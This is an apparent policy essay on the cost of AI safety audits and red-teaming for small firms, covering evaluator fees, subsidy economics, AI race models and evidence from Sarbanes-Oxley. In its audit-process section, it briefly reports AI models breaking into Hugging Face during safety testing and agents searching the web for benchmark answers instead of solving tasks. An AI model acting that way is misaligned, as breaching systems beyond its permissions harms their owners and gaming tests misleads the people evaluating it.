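# Subsidised safety audits and red-teaming for small AI firms

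## What safety audits cost and why small firms pay proportionally more

In a safety audit, an organisation independent of the developer, called an evaluator, carries out a structured check of whether an AI system or its developer meets stated safety requirements. Many audits include some red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system behave harmfully or fail. Developers hire evaluators because a law or a large customer requires it, or because they want to learn how their product behaves before the public does. The price depends mostly on what the evaluator tests and how thoroughly, and very little on the developer's revenue. A start-up with ten staff can therefore be charged about as much as a company with ten thousand, which is the usual argument for public help with the cost.

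### What the evaluator does

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines auditing as a structured process for judging an organisation's behaviour against principles, regulations or norms. It defines a red team exercise as a structured search for flaws by people who adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu et al., 2022) sorts audits by who conducts them: the company itself, a customer checking a supplier, or an independent body. It also notes that consultants whom the developer hires and pays are hard to classify. Some people count their work as third-party auditing, although the fee ties them to the firm they audit. Such consultants do much of the commercial testing of AI.

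Suppose a twelve-person company sells pharmacies an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. It rents the underlying language model from a large developer and has written the instructions, filters and data connections around it. An audit starts with scoping, when the evaluator and client agree which version of the assistant to test, against which requirements, and what would count as a failure, such as giving a wrong dose or revealing a stranger's prescription record. Scoping matters a lot for the price. Raji and colleagues warned that unclear standards and scope lead to unfocused and expensive assessments. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, works out the task requirements with the client before it defines the service.

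Giving an evaluator access also adds to the cost of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, describes four levels of assurance. Even the lowest requires more access than a customer has. The evaluator gets programmatic access to several versions of the system, can read the model's written reasoning and switch safety filters off and on, and sees some internal documents. The next level adds samples of training logs, records of release decisions and interviews with staff across the company. Someone at the client has to arrange all this, and a lawyer has to write the confidentiality terms. At a company of twelve, the person arranging it is probably one of the engineers building the product.

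The evaluator then designs the tests. Some are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others are adversarial tests, which the industry body Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes as structured attempts to get round a model's safeguards with techniques that malicious actors might use. Setting up even one existing benchmark could take a person-week, according to Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, before they wrote shared software that cut the job to hours.

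During the test runs, software gives the system tasks and records what it does. This is cheap for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. It is much more expensive for an agent, which works through many steps using tools such as a web browser, because one task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that developers bill for). Agents with hacking skills also need a sealed environment. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

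After that, people have to review what happened during the runs. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help read the logs of their own runs. They found problems that a table of scores would not have shown. Some agents had searched the web for a benchmark's answers instead of solving the tasks, and some had used the wrong credit card to book flights.

Finally, the evaluator writes a report, the client corrects factual errors in it and fixes the problems it can, and the evaluator tests again. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. This makes an audit more of a recurring cost than a one-off one.

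### What it costs

Almost none of these steps costs less for a small client. Designing a test for wrong doses takes as many days for a small firm's assistant as for a large firm's. The cost of the runs depends on the number of tasks, the number of repeats and the price of the model. The time needed to write the report depends on the findings. Interviews are an exception, since an evaluator can talk to everyone at a twelve-person start-up in a couple of days. A company with forty AI systems also needs more testing than a company with one. But the cost per system has a floor, which lawyers and economists call a fixed compliance cost when a rule makes the audit compulsory.

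Computing is the audit cost with the best public figures. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. Testing one agent on eight of those benchmarks costs far less, a median of roughly $800 in fees to model providers, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which reuses the leaderboard's data.

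The $800 covers only one run, and agents are so erratic that one run proves little. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The same article puts one run of PaperBench, which has an agent replicate twenty machine-learning papers, at about $9,500, and eight runs at more than $75,000. Retesting after fixes multiplies the cost again. One run of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, costs several hundred dollars, and *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that many practitioners can't afford to test often when a development cycle involves dozens of runs.

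For most small firms, people will still cost more than computing. One supplier on the British government's purchasing marketplace charges £1,600 a day for AI penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), £1,800 for a red team engagement and £2,000 for AI consultancy, according to its *Services Rate Card* (2026). Its ordinary penetration testing costs £1,200 a day, so the AI version costs a third more. Suppliers sell this kind of work by the day, whoever is buying. *G-Cloud 15 Pricing* (2026) lists a general security risk assessment at £975 a day, so a "small" job of five days costs £4,875 and a "large" job of twenty days costs £19,500.

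Whole contracts run to six figures. Advai's listed price for its testing and red-teaming platform is £30,000 a licence a month, with no free trial. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, awarded Advai £280,560 before tax for nine months of expert support to a service that helps financial firms test AI before they deploy it, according to the FCA's award notice, *AI Live Testing Support* (2025). That is about £31,000 a month, close to the list price, but the contract serves a programme and doesn't show what auditing one firm would cost. In an older contract that is closer to a single job, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agreed to pay £160,750 before tax for human experts to red-team AI models, according to DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024).

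A rough estimate from the day rates gives a similar cost. Two specialists working for six weeks would bill sixty days, which comes to £108,000 at £1,800 a day. Three people working for eight weeks at £1,600 a day would cost £192,000. The lightest audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* take from a few weeks to a few months, so both durations are reasonable for a model developer. For the pharmacy assistant, a ten-day test costing under £20,000 could be enough.

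### The same bill for different firms

If an audit costs €150,000, a firm with annual revenue of €1 million would spend 15% of its revenue on it. The same audit would take 1.5% of revenue at a firm with €10 million and 0.015% at a firm with €1 billion. Even if the largest firm audited forty AI products at that price, it would spend €6 million, or 0.6% of its revenue, which is still one twenty-fifth of the share spent by the €1 million firm.

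Comparing the audit's cost with revenue may understate the burden on a small firm. With a profit margin of 20%, the firm with €1 million in revenue earns €200,000, and the audit takes three quarters of it. Many AI start-ups have no profit, and some have no revenue, so a better measure is how long their cash will last. For a start-up that spends €100,000 a month, the audit uses up six weeks of cash, not counting its own engineers' hours. If each major release needs a new audit and there are two a year, these figures double.

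Two complaints about audit costs are often confused. The first is that small firms lose ground to large ones when the same rule binds both. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that start-ups without the capacity for even a light audit might decide not to launch. The second is that careful firms lose ground to careless ones of any size when no rule binds either. For example, if two firms each have €1 million in revenue and only one pays €150,000 for an audit, the other can spend the same amount on two engineers or cut its prices by 15%. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues also worry that a careless developer can make the same safety claims at lower expense.

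They also give the best reply, which is that a credible audit can win business. Governments and regulated industries may prefer an audited supplier, and insurers may offer it better terms. I expect this to help a firm selling to hospitals or banks much more than one selling a photo app, because a hospital has staff who read audit reports.

Addressing one of the two complaints can make the other worse. Requiring every firm to be audited removes the advantage careless firms get from skipping audits, but it puts small firms at a disadvantage because they pay proportionally more. Exempting small firms removes that disadvantage but again gives careless small firms an advantage over careful ones. A subsidy can ease both problems, at taxpayers' expense.

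### When a subsidy is worth paying

An audit costs c and brings the firm a private benefit b, such as a contract it would otherwise have lost or a lawsuit it avoids. It also brings other people a benefit e, because users come to less harm and other developers learn from the evaluator's findings. The firm buys the audit only if b is at least c, because it doesn't receive e, but society gains whenever b + e is greater than c. A subsidy therefore adds value when c is greater than b but less than b + e. If b is at least c, the firm would have bought the audit anyway, and the subsidy only transfers money to it. If b + e is less than c, the audit costs more than its total benefit, even if a subsidy covers it.

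In a hypothetical example, ten small firms can each buy an audit for €150,000, and each audit is worth €90,000 to other people. The benefits to the firms themselves, in thousands of euros, are 240, 200, 160, 140, 120, 100, 80, 50, 40 and 10. The first three firms buy audits without help. The next four do not, although the total benefit of each audit would exceed its cost. For the seventh firm, the total benefit would be €170,000, against a cost of €150,000. For the last three firms, the total benefit would be less than the cost.

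In this scenario, the state offers a flat grant to any firm that buys an audit. Additionality is the share of subsidised audits that would not have happened without the subsidy. The net gain is the benefits of the extra audits minus their cost. In the last column, each euro raised in tax costs the economy an assumed extra 20 cents.

| Grant per audit | Audits | Extra audits | Additionality | Public spending | Net gain | Net gain after tax cost |
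|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | 5 | 2 | 40% | €150,000 | €140,000 | €110,000 |
| €70,000 | 7 | 4 | 57% | €490,000 | €200,000 | €102,000 |
| €150,000 | 10 | 7 | 70% | €1,500,000 | €120,000 | −€180,000 |

A ministry that judged its programme by additionality alone would choose the €150,000 grant, which is the worst of the schemes. It pays the whole bill and brings in seven extra firms, but the audits of three of them are not worth what they cost. The choice between the two smaller grants is close, and it reverses if the tax cost is 15 cents instead of 20. In principle, the state could do better than any of these grants by paying each of the four middle firms exactly the gap between b and c, for a total of €160,000. But it would need to know b, which every applicant has a reason to understate.

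Some firms would gain more than €150,000 from an audit but cannot pay for it upfront. For them, a loan would work as well as a grant. A subsidy could also raise fees more than it raises the number of audits, because qualified evaluators are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialist evaluators of the most capable models employ only a few hundred people full-time. The shortage looks less severe for ordinary commercial testing. The FCA received 14 bids for its contract, and six of the seven in the final stage came from small or medium-sized firms.

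### Which small firms

The benefit to others also varies greatly between firms, and headcount is a poor guide to it. EU law defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as a firm with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover or a balance sheet below set limits. That category includes both the maker of the pharmacy assistant and a thirty-person laboratory that trains its own models on rented computers.

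The two need different tests. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes a model from a system, which is an application built on the model with its own data, filters and users. One model can underlie many systems with different risks. The pharmacy firm needs to test whether its system gives dangerous advice, leaks records or obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. It has no sensible way to find out whether the rented model could help somebody make a pathogen, and little reason to pay for the attempt, since the model's developer is better placed to answer that question. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues say that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited.

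The thirty-person laboratory has no upstream developer, so it needs its own tests for dangerous capabilities and for how easily users can remove the safeguards, plus a check on whether thieves could copy the model. A small developer's model may also be more dangerous than its general test scores suggest if it was trained on specialised data, such as biology. Here c is high and e may be very high, so the case for a subsidy is strong and the case for an exemption is weak. A start-up whose product suggests recipes has low c and low e, so the case for exempting it is stronger than the case for subsidising it.

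### The options

Governments have five main ways to deal with the cost. They can exempt firms below some threshold of revenue, staff or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). This costs the treasury nothing but leaves the public exposed to any risk the audits would have caught. They can lighten the duty for small firms, with shorter paperwork or lower fees. They can subsidise audits through grants, vouchers or tax credits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a mathematical model of AI developers and the companies that build on their models, finds that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but need public money, whereas compulsory audits and fines need no public money but reduce profits. Governments can also run a free test facility, or publish tools and results for others to reuse. Hugging Face's article argues that laboratories,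 academics and auditors now pay separately for largely the same test runs, and that outside checks of the most expensive systems will stay partial "unless someone subsidizes the cost directly".

The fifth option is pooled funding, in which many firms or the state pay into a fund and a separate body pays the evaluators. A levy of 0.02% on the billion-euro company would raise €200,000 a year, more than enough for one small developer's audit. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed a similar arrangement for red-teaming, in which developers would split the cost of a shared team of professionals so that smaller organisations could use people they could never hire alone. Pooling also makes evaluators less dependent on the firms they test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues list levies, insurers and regulator-run funds as possible payers, but decline to recommend any of them because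 there is so little evidence on how well they work.

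## Models of a race in which safety slows a company down

Since 2013, researchers have worked on mathematical models of the complaint that careful firms lose ground to careless ones. In most of these models, several developers race for a prize. The main disadvantage of safety precautions is that they slow a developer down, so each developer has to decide how much delay to accept.

### A race between two teams

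*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − h to each loser, where h measures hostility between teams. If h is 0, the losers don't mind who wins, and if h is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

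Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and h = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both have chosen the same s, and one considers cutting it by a tiny amount ε. The cut would raise its chance of winning by ε, and winning instead of losing is worth s, so it would gain εs. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in those cases the cut would add ε to the risk of disaster, so it would lose ε/2. The cut is worthwhile whenever s is above one half, so both teams keep cutting until s reaches one half, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. With n teams, s = µ/(hn), up to a maximum of 1.

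Now suppose both teams learn that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The weaker team could score 0.6 by dropping every precaution, so the stronger team can set its safety level no higher than 0.2 if it wants to be sure of winning. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If each team knew only its own capability, the stronger one would choose a safety level of 0.4 and win with a 60% chance of disaster.

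Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, more hostility between teams always raises the risk of disaster, and the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With µ = 5 and h = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

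Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. By their reasoning, a subsidy that keeps small teams going would usually add to the danger. However, the argument applies only to firms in a winner-takes-all race for very powerful AI, so it doesn't cover the company selling an assistant to pharmacies.

### When careless firms get copied

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts many rounds. A safe firm pays a cost c each round and advances one step. An unsafe firm pays nothing and advances v steps, where v is greater than 1. The firms share each round's revenue R in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize. An unsafe firm loses everything with probability r. Firms copy those that are earning more rather than calculating their best strategy, so profitable strategies spread.

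Suppose unsafe firms move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the risk r is 60%, and the prize is much larger than the revenue earned along the way. If two safe firms splitting the prize each earn 1 per round, two unsafe firms splitting it each earn 0.6 on average, because they reach it 1.5 times as fast but keep it only 40% of the time. An unsafe firm racing a safe one doesn't have to split the prize, so it earns 1.2 on average and the safe firm earns nothing. Each firm therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but when both are unsafe, each earns less than if both were safe.

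In general, safe play is better for both firms when r is above 1 − 1/v, but it spreads only when r is above 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, fear of losing everything keeps firms safe without regulation. Below 33%, both firms gain from taking the risk, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would do harm there. I would not rely on that warning for products that can hurt the public, because the model includes only the effects on the firms. Between the two thresholds, unsafe play spreads even though safe play is better for both firms. This range widens as more firms join, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe firm, which then wins the race.

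Neither threshold contains c, the cost of being safe. When the prize is large and close, that cost matters little compared with the delay safety causes. A grant that pays an evaluator's fee but leaves the firm waiting three months for a slot would therefore change nothing in this version of the race, but faster audits would help. When the prize is far off, firms depend on their revenue, so c matters a great deal.

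### Rewards against sanctions

A follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), lets safe firms change their rivals' speed. A sanctioning firm slows down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities. A rewarding firm speeds up a safe rival, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. Both kinds of firm give up some of their own speed to do this.

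Sanctions usually reduced unsafe play more than rewards did in the range where it is a problem. They could work even when they slowed the sanctioning firm as much as its rival. In the extreme case, both firms stop moving, which is safe, but neither ever finishes. Rewards had to speed up the recipient more than they slowed the giver. With v = 1.5, safe firms can compete with unsafe ones without rewards only if the risk is at least 78%. A reward that speeds up the recipient by half a step more than it slows the giver lowers that threshold to 67%. Rewards worked better than sanctions only when they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient much more.

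When the risk is low, strong sanctions suppress fast development that would have left both firms better off, whereas rewards don't. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft. A subsidised audit is closer to a reward, which is an argument for using it with new kinds of AI product.

The model also shows why firms are unlikely to provide the rewards themselves. A safe firm that accepts rewards without giving any always does better than one that gives them, so rewarding firms stay rare. The model doesn't include a government, but the result suggests that someone other than the competitors should pay.

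### Paying the most compliant entrants

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Bornstein, Che and colleagues, describes a regulator that sets a minimum standard and a deadline. Each developer decides how much to spend on meeting the standard and submits its model. The regulator bans any model that falls short, pairs up the rest at random, and gives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the more compliant model in each pair. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers can't recover what they spent.

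With a minimum standard alone, no developer has a reason to exceed it, and a developer stays out if releasing its model is worth less to it than compliance costs. The premium changes both decisions. For example, a firm that values release at €138,000 would stay out if compliance cost €150,000. If there were also a premium worth €60,000 to the firm, and the total values of the firms that enter were spread evenly up to €300,000, the formulas of Bornstein and colleagues imply that it should enter and spend about €167,000. It would have a 55% chance of the premium and expect to come out roughly €5,000 ahead.

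In simulations, the auction raised participation by up to 15% and spending on compliance by up to 20%, compared with the minimum standard alone. Participation hardly changed when compliance was very cheap or very expensive. These figures come from formulas and randomly drawn values, so they describe what perfectly calculating firms would do. The one experiment with real AI models, which classified photographs of faces, confirmed only that fairer results required more data and so more money.

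I doubt the auction would do much for small firms. Compliance costs every firm the same, so those with the least to gain from releasing a model still drop out first. Of the firms that enter, those that value the premium most spend the most and tend to win it. Some of the extra money would go to companies that would have met the standard anyway.

### Newer models and an experiment

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper studies is for the leader to pause and let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

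Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model gives a different result. Its teams choose once and can't respond later, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. The assumption that firms can respond to each other seems closer to how companies behave, and it gives outside evaluators another use, since they can report on models the public hasn't seen. In Fudenberg and Koh's cautious equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races, because only the leader's capability creates risk. That would support exempting small developers, but only those that trail in every dangerous capability.

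Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback on winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was higher, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

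Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had just made one. This held in every version of the analysis, which covered 338 players. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When a player and their rival had both chosen safely in the previous round, players who were further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and disappeared when players' first moves were left out. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. If the result about rivals carries over to companies, a subsidy that makes one firm safer might also make its competitors a little safer.

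### Does safety really cost a firm business?

In all these models, precautions hold a developer back. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published an unusually direct measurement of this effect. Before releasing the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model (the files that let anyone run and modify it), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it three attempts to take control of each program. A version trained with the removed material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

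The older Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%, so Moonshot gave up only a small part of its progress. It did fall behind a competitor on this test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. Constantin also reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a general test of coding agents, slightly below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A version with the cyberattack material might have scored higher, but the released model is clearly competitive. The customers most likely to notice the loss are security teams that want a model to attack their own systems.

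Removing data takes away an ability, while an audit takes money and time and changes the product only if the evaluator finds something to fix. Moonshot may also have had reasons to be careful that were unrelated to customers. The week before the release, China had proposed export controls on AI that generates malware, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

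The case that safety wins business is mostly theoretical. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* considers companies that build products on a rented AI model and face fines or lose reputation when it fails. A safer product therefore costs less to run, so its maker can take sales from rivals. Competition pushes these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer of the underlying model may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. The analysis covers everyday failures such as bad advice and leaves out catastrophes.

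That is a good description of the pharmacy assistant but a poor one of a laboratory whose model could help somebody make a pathogen. It also depends on accidents hurting the firm that caused them. Records of contracts lost for lack of an audit, or of insurance discounts for having one, would be much better evidence. Britain's public contracts for AI testing show that government bodies will pay evaluators, but not that a hospital will pay more for a product an evaluator has tested.

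### What happens when firms differ in size

Hardly any of this work deals with differences between small and large firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its assumption of two identical players among its limitations. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) varies which firms compete with each other, but every pair plays the same game. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model differ in capability but have no budgets.

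The equations of Han and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Suppose the prize is remote, nobody catches unsafe firms, and each firm is either always safe or always unsafe. If we take two small firms to have the paper's values (R = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5), safe play spreads only if the risk r is above 64%. For two large firms with ten times the revenue and the same cost of safety, the threshold is 23%. If a subsidy pays the whole cost, the threshold is 18% for both pairs. The same subsidy per firm therefore lowers the threshold by 46 percentage points for the small firms and by five for the large ones.

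This supports giving the money to small firms, although it compares two separate races and doesn't cover a small firm racing a large one. In a mixed race, the large firm could also hire extra staff to make up for the delay, which would leave the small firm worse off than these figures suggest. But a large firm has a more valuable reputation to lose, so it might be more careful even without a subsidy. The models can't show how much a fixed cost hurts small companies in practice, so data from older laws matter. They also leave out people outside the race whom an unsafe product might harm, and the benefit to those people is the reason to spend public money on an audit.

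## Sarbanes-Oxley and the GDPR: measured effects on small companies

Two older laws show how compliance duties affect companies. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It made listed companies pay an outside auditor to test their safeguards against error and fraud. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, restricts how organisations collect, store and share personal data.

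Economists have good evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley and the GDPR raised costs, and fairly good evidence that costs rose more for small firms relative to their size. Critics of both laws also claim that markets became more concentrated as a result, but the evidence for a lasting increase in concentration is much weaker.

### The audit of internal controls

Internal controls are the routines that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as having two people approve each large payment. Under section 404(a) of Sarbanes-Oxley, managers assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. Under section 404(b), the company's outside auditor tests the controls too. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, the auditor has to check both the controls' design and whether they work in practice, which goes beyond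 an ordinary audit of the accounts.

Section 404 requires companies to disclose weaknesses in their controls, but not to fix them. The duty to disclose was new, but US listed companies had needed adequate controls since 1977, as *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) points out in its review of more than 120 papers. Lawmakers relied on investors and the threat of lawsuits to get companies to fix the weaknesses.

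The duty depends on a company's public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. Companies with a float of $75 million or more had to comply from November 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, kept postponing the date for smaller companies. Their managers had to start assessing controls at the end of 2007, but Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's test in 2010. In 2012 it also exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. Since 2020, companies with a float of up to $700 million have been exempt from the auditor's test if their annual revenue is below $100 million.

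Researchers could measure what the audit cost by comparing companies on either side of the $75 million threshold, since a company with a float of $80 million had to buy an audit and a very similar company with a float of $70 million did not.

### What the audit cost

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above the threshold with companies just below it. It found that section 404 made reported earnings more conservative but also imposed real costs, and on balance reduced the market value of small firms. Coates and Srinivasan report Iliev's estimate of the increase in audit fees as 86%, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million, while *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) gives his estimate as 98%.

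According to the abstract of Iliev's 2007 draft, which Sequence Inc. (2007) reproduced, annual fees rose from $370,700 to $882,300 and discretionary accruals fell by $8.8 million. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement, such as an estimate of how many customers will pay their bills, so a fall suggests less flattering accounts.

An extra cost of $528,000 a year could explain a fall in share prices, even though it is only 0.4% of a $135 million company's value. If investors expected the company to pay it for ever and discounted future costs at 7% a year, they would value the company about $7.5 million, or 5.6%, lower.

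Investors who assumed the cost would stay that high were probably too pessimistic. Iliev measured costs in the first year, when companies were setting up systems and auditors were learning the job. Some companies were also catching up on controls they should have had since 1977. In 2007 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets US auditing standards, let auditors concentrate on the main risks and rely more on other people's work. Most companies in a large SEC survey said the changes had cut their costs by at least 25% a year. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the auditor's test, according to Coates and Srinivasan.

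Jenny McCallen and three colleagues, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019, did not find a steady decline. They compared companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Those that had to comply paid 50% more in audit fees than those that didn't. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then widened again from 2011, after regulators had pressed auditors to test controls more carefully. They also estimated that complying companies spent 25% more on general overheads. That seems too much to attribute to one audit, since overheads include marketing and office salaries. Companies that deliberately stay below the compliance threshold may differ from those above it in other ways.

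The most recent figures come from GAO, which followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. The median company's audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. They had already risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a trial run, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that companies without the exemption paid 19% more than those with it. It warned that its sample may not represent US companies in general.

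The 13% increase is far smaller than Iliev's near-doubling, but GAO's companies were probably larger, since $219,000 is 13% of an audit bill well above $1 million. A smaller company may face a steep rise. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

### The burden by company size

RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces 2004 figures from an earlier GAO report on median audit fees as a percentage of revenue. Some companies filed a report on their internal controls that year and others didn't.

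| Total value of shares | No controls report | Controls report | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.79% | 1.14% | 0.35 |
| $75–250 million | 0.35% | 0.56% | 0.21 |
| $250–500 million | 0.26% | 0.40% | 0.14 |
| $500–700 million | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.10 |
| $700 million–1 billion | 0.12% | 0.25% | 0.13 |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.06 |

Relative to revenue, the difference was almost six times as large for the smallest companies as for the largest. Relative to what companies without a report paid, it was smaller for the smallest companies (44%) than for the largest (86%). Revenue is the better measure because it shows how much a company has available to pay the bill. The top row calls for some caution because most companies that small were exempt, and the few that filed a report were therefore unusual.

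Ewens and colleagues used an SEC survey to estimate how the total cost of section 404 grows with a company's size. They found that a 1% increase in public float is associated with a 0.456% increase in cost. A company with ten times the float therefore pays about 2.9 times as much, which is 71% less per dollar of float. Section 404 thus burdens small companies disproportionately, but less than a fixed cost would, since the larger company would then pay 90% less per dollar of float.

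The pattern continues among very large companies. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, which GAO cites, companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance work, and those with revenue above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million.

### Companies that stayed below the line

An exemption for small companies gives them a reason to stay small. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared exempt companies with companies of roughly similar size that had already crossed the threshold. For most of the period studied, a company that had crossed could regain the exemption only if its float and revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years, so it gained nothing by letting its float fall back to $74 million. To allow for existing differences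 between the groups, the paper examined how the gap between them changed after the law.

A company was exempt if its float was below $75 million on the last day of the second quarter of its financial year. Relative to the comparison group, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below that threshold a year later. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter.

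Ewens and colleagues looked for bunching, an unusually large number of companies just below a threshold. They found it at $75 million only after the law took effect, and found none at made-up thresholds they tested as a check. They then used the bunching to estimate the cost of compliance.

They estimate that a company whose float would have been $95 million without the rule was indifferent between complying and shrinking its float to $75 million. Shrinking it would have meant replacing shares with debt, raising the company's debt-to-assets ratio by 10.8 percentage points. Based on earlier research on the cost of carrying too much debt, this would have cost $122,000 a year. Complying must therefore have cost about the same, including the cost of the earlier filing deadlines that applied above the threshold.

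This is a net cost, because a company that expects the audit to lower its borrowing costs has less reason to avoid it. It corresponds to c − b in the earlier subsidy example, the gap that a grant has to fill. In surveys, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median gross cost of $510,000. If both figures are right, a grant covering about a quarter of the gross cost would have been enough for the undecided company. But Ewens and colleagues suspect that companies exaggerate their costs in surveys to win relief, so the fraction needed may be higher.

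Gao and colleagues found that companies cut investment to stay small, whereas Ewens and colleagues found changes in debt and payouts but none in investment. The difference matters a lot for judging the exemption, because an extra dividend harms the economy much less than a cancelled factory. A separate study by Albuquerque and Zhu, which Coates and Srinivasan describe, supports Ewens and colleagues. It found that investment fell by similar amounts in companies above and below the exemption threshold, and that the decline had begun by 1999, before the law existed.

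Bunching at $75 million had also almost disappeared by 2010–2015. Cheaper compliance could explain this, but that is hard to reconcile with McCallen's finding that the fee gap widened again from 2011.

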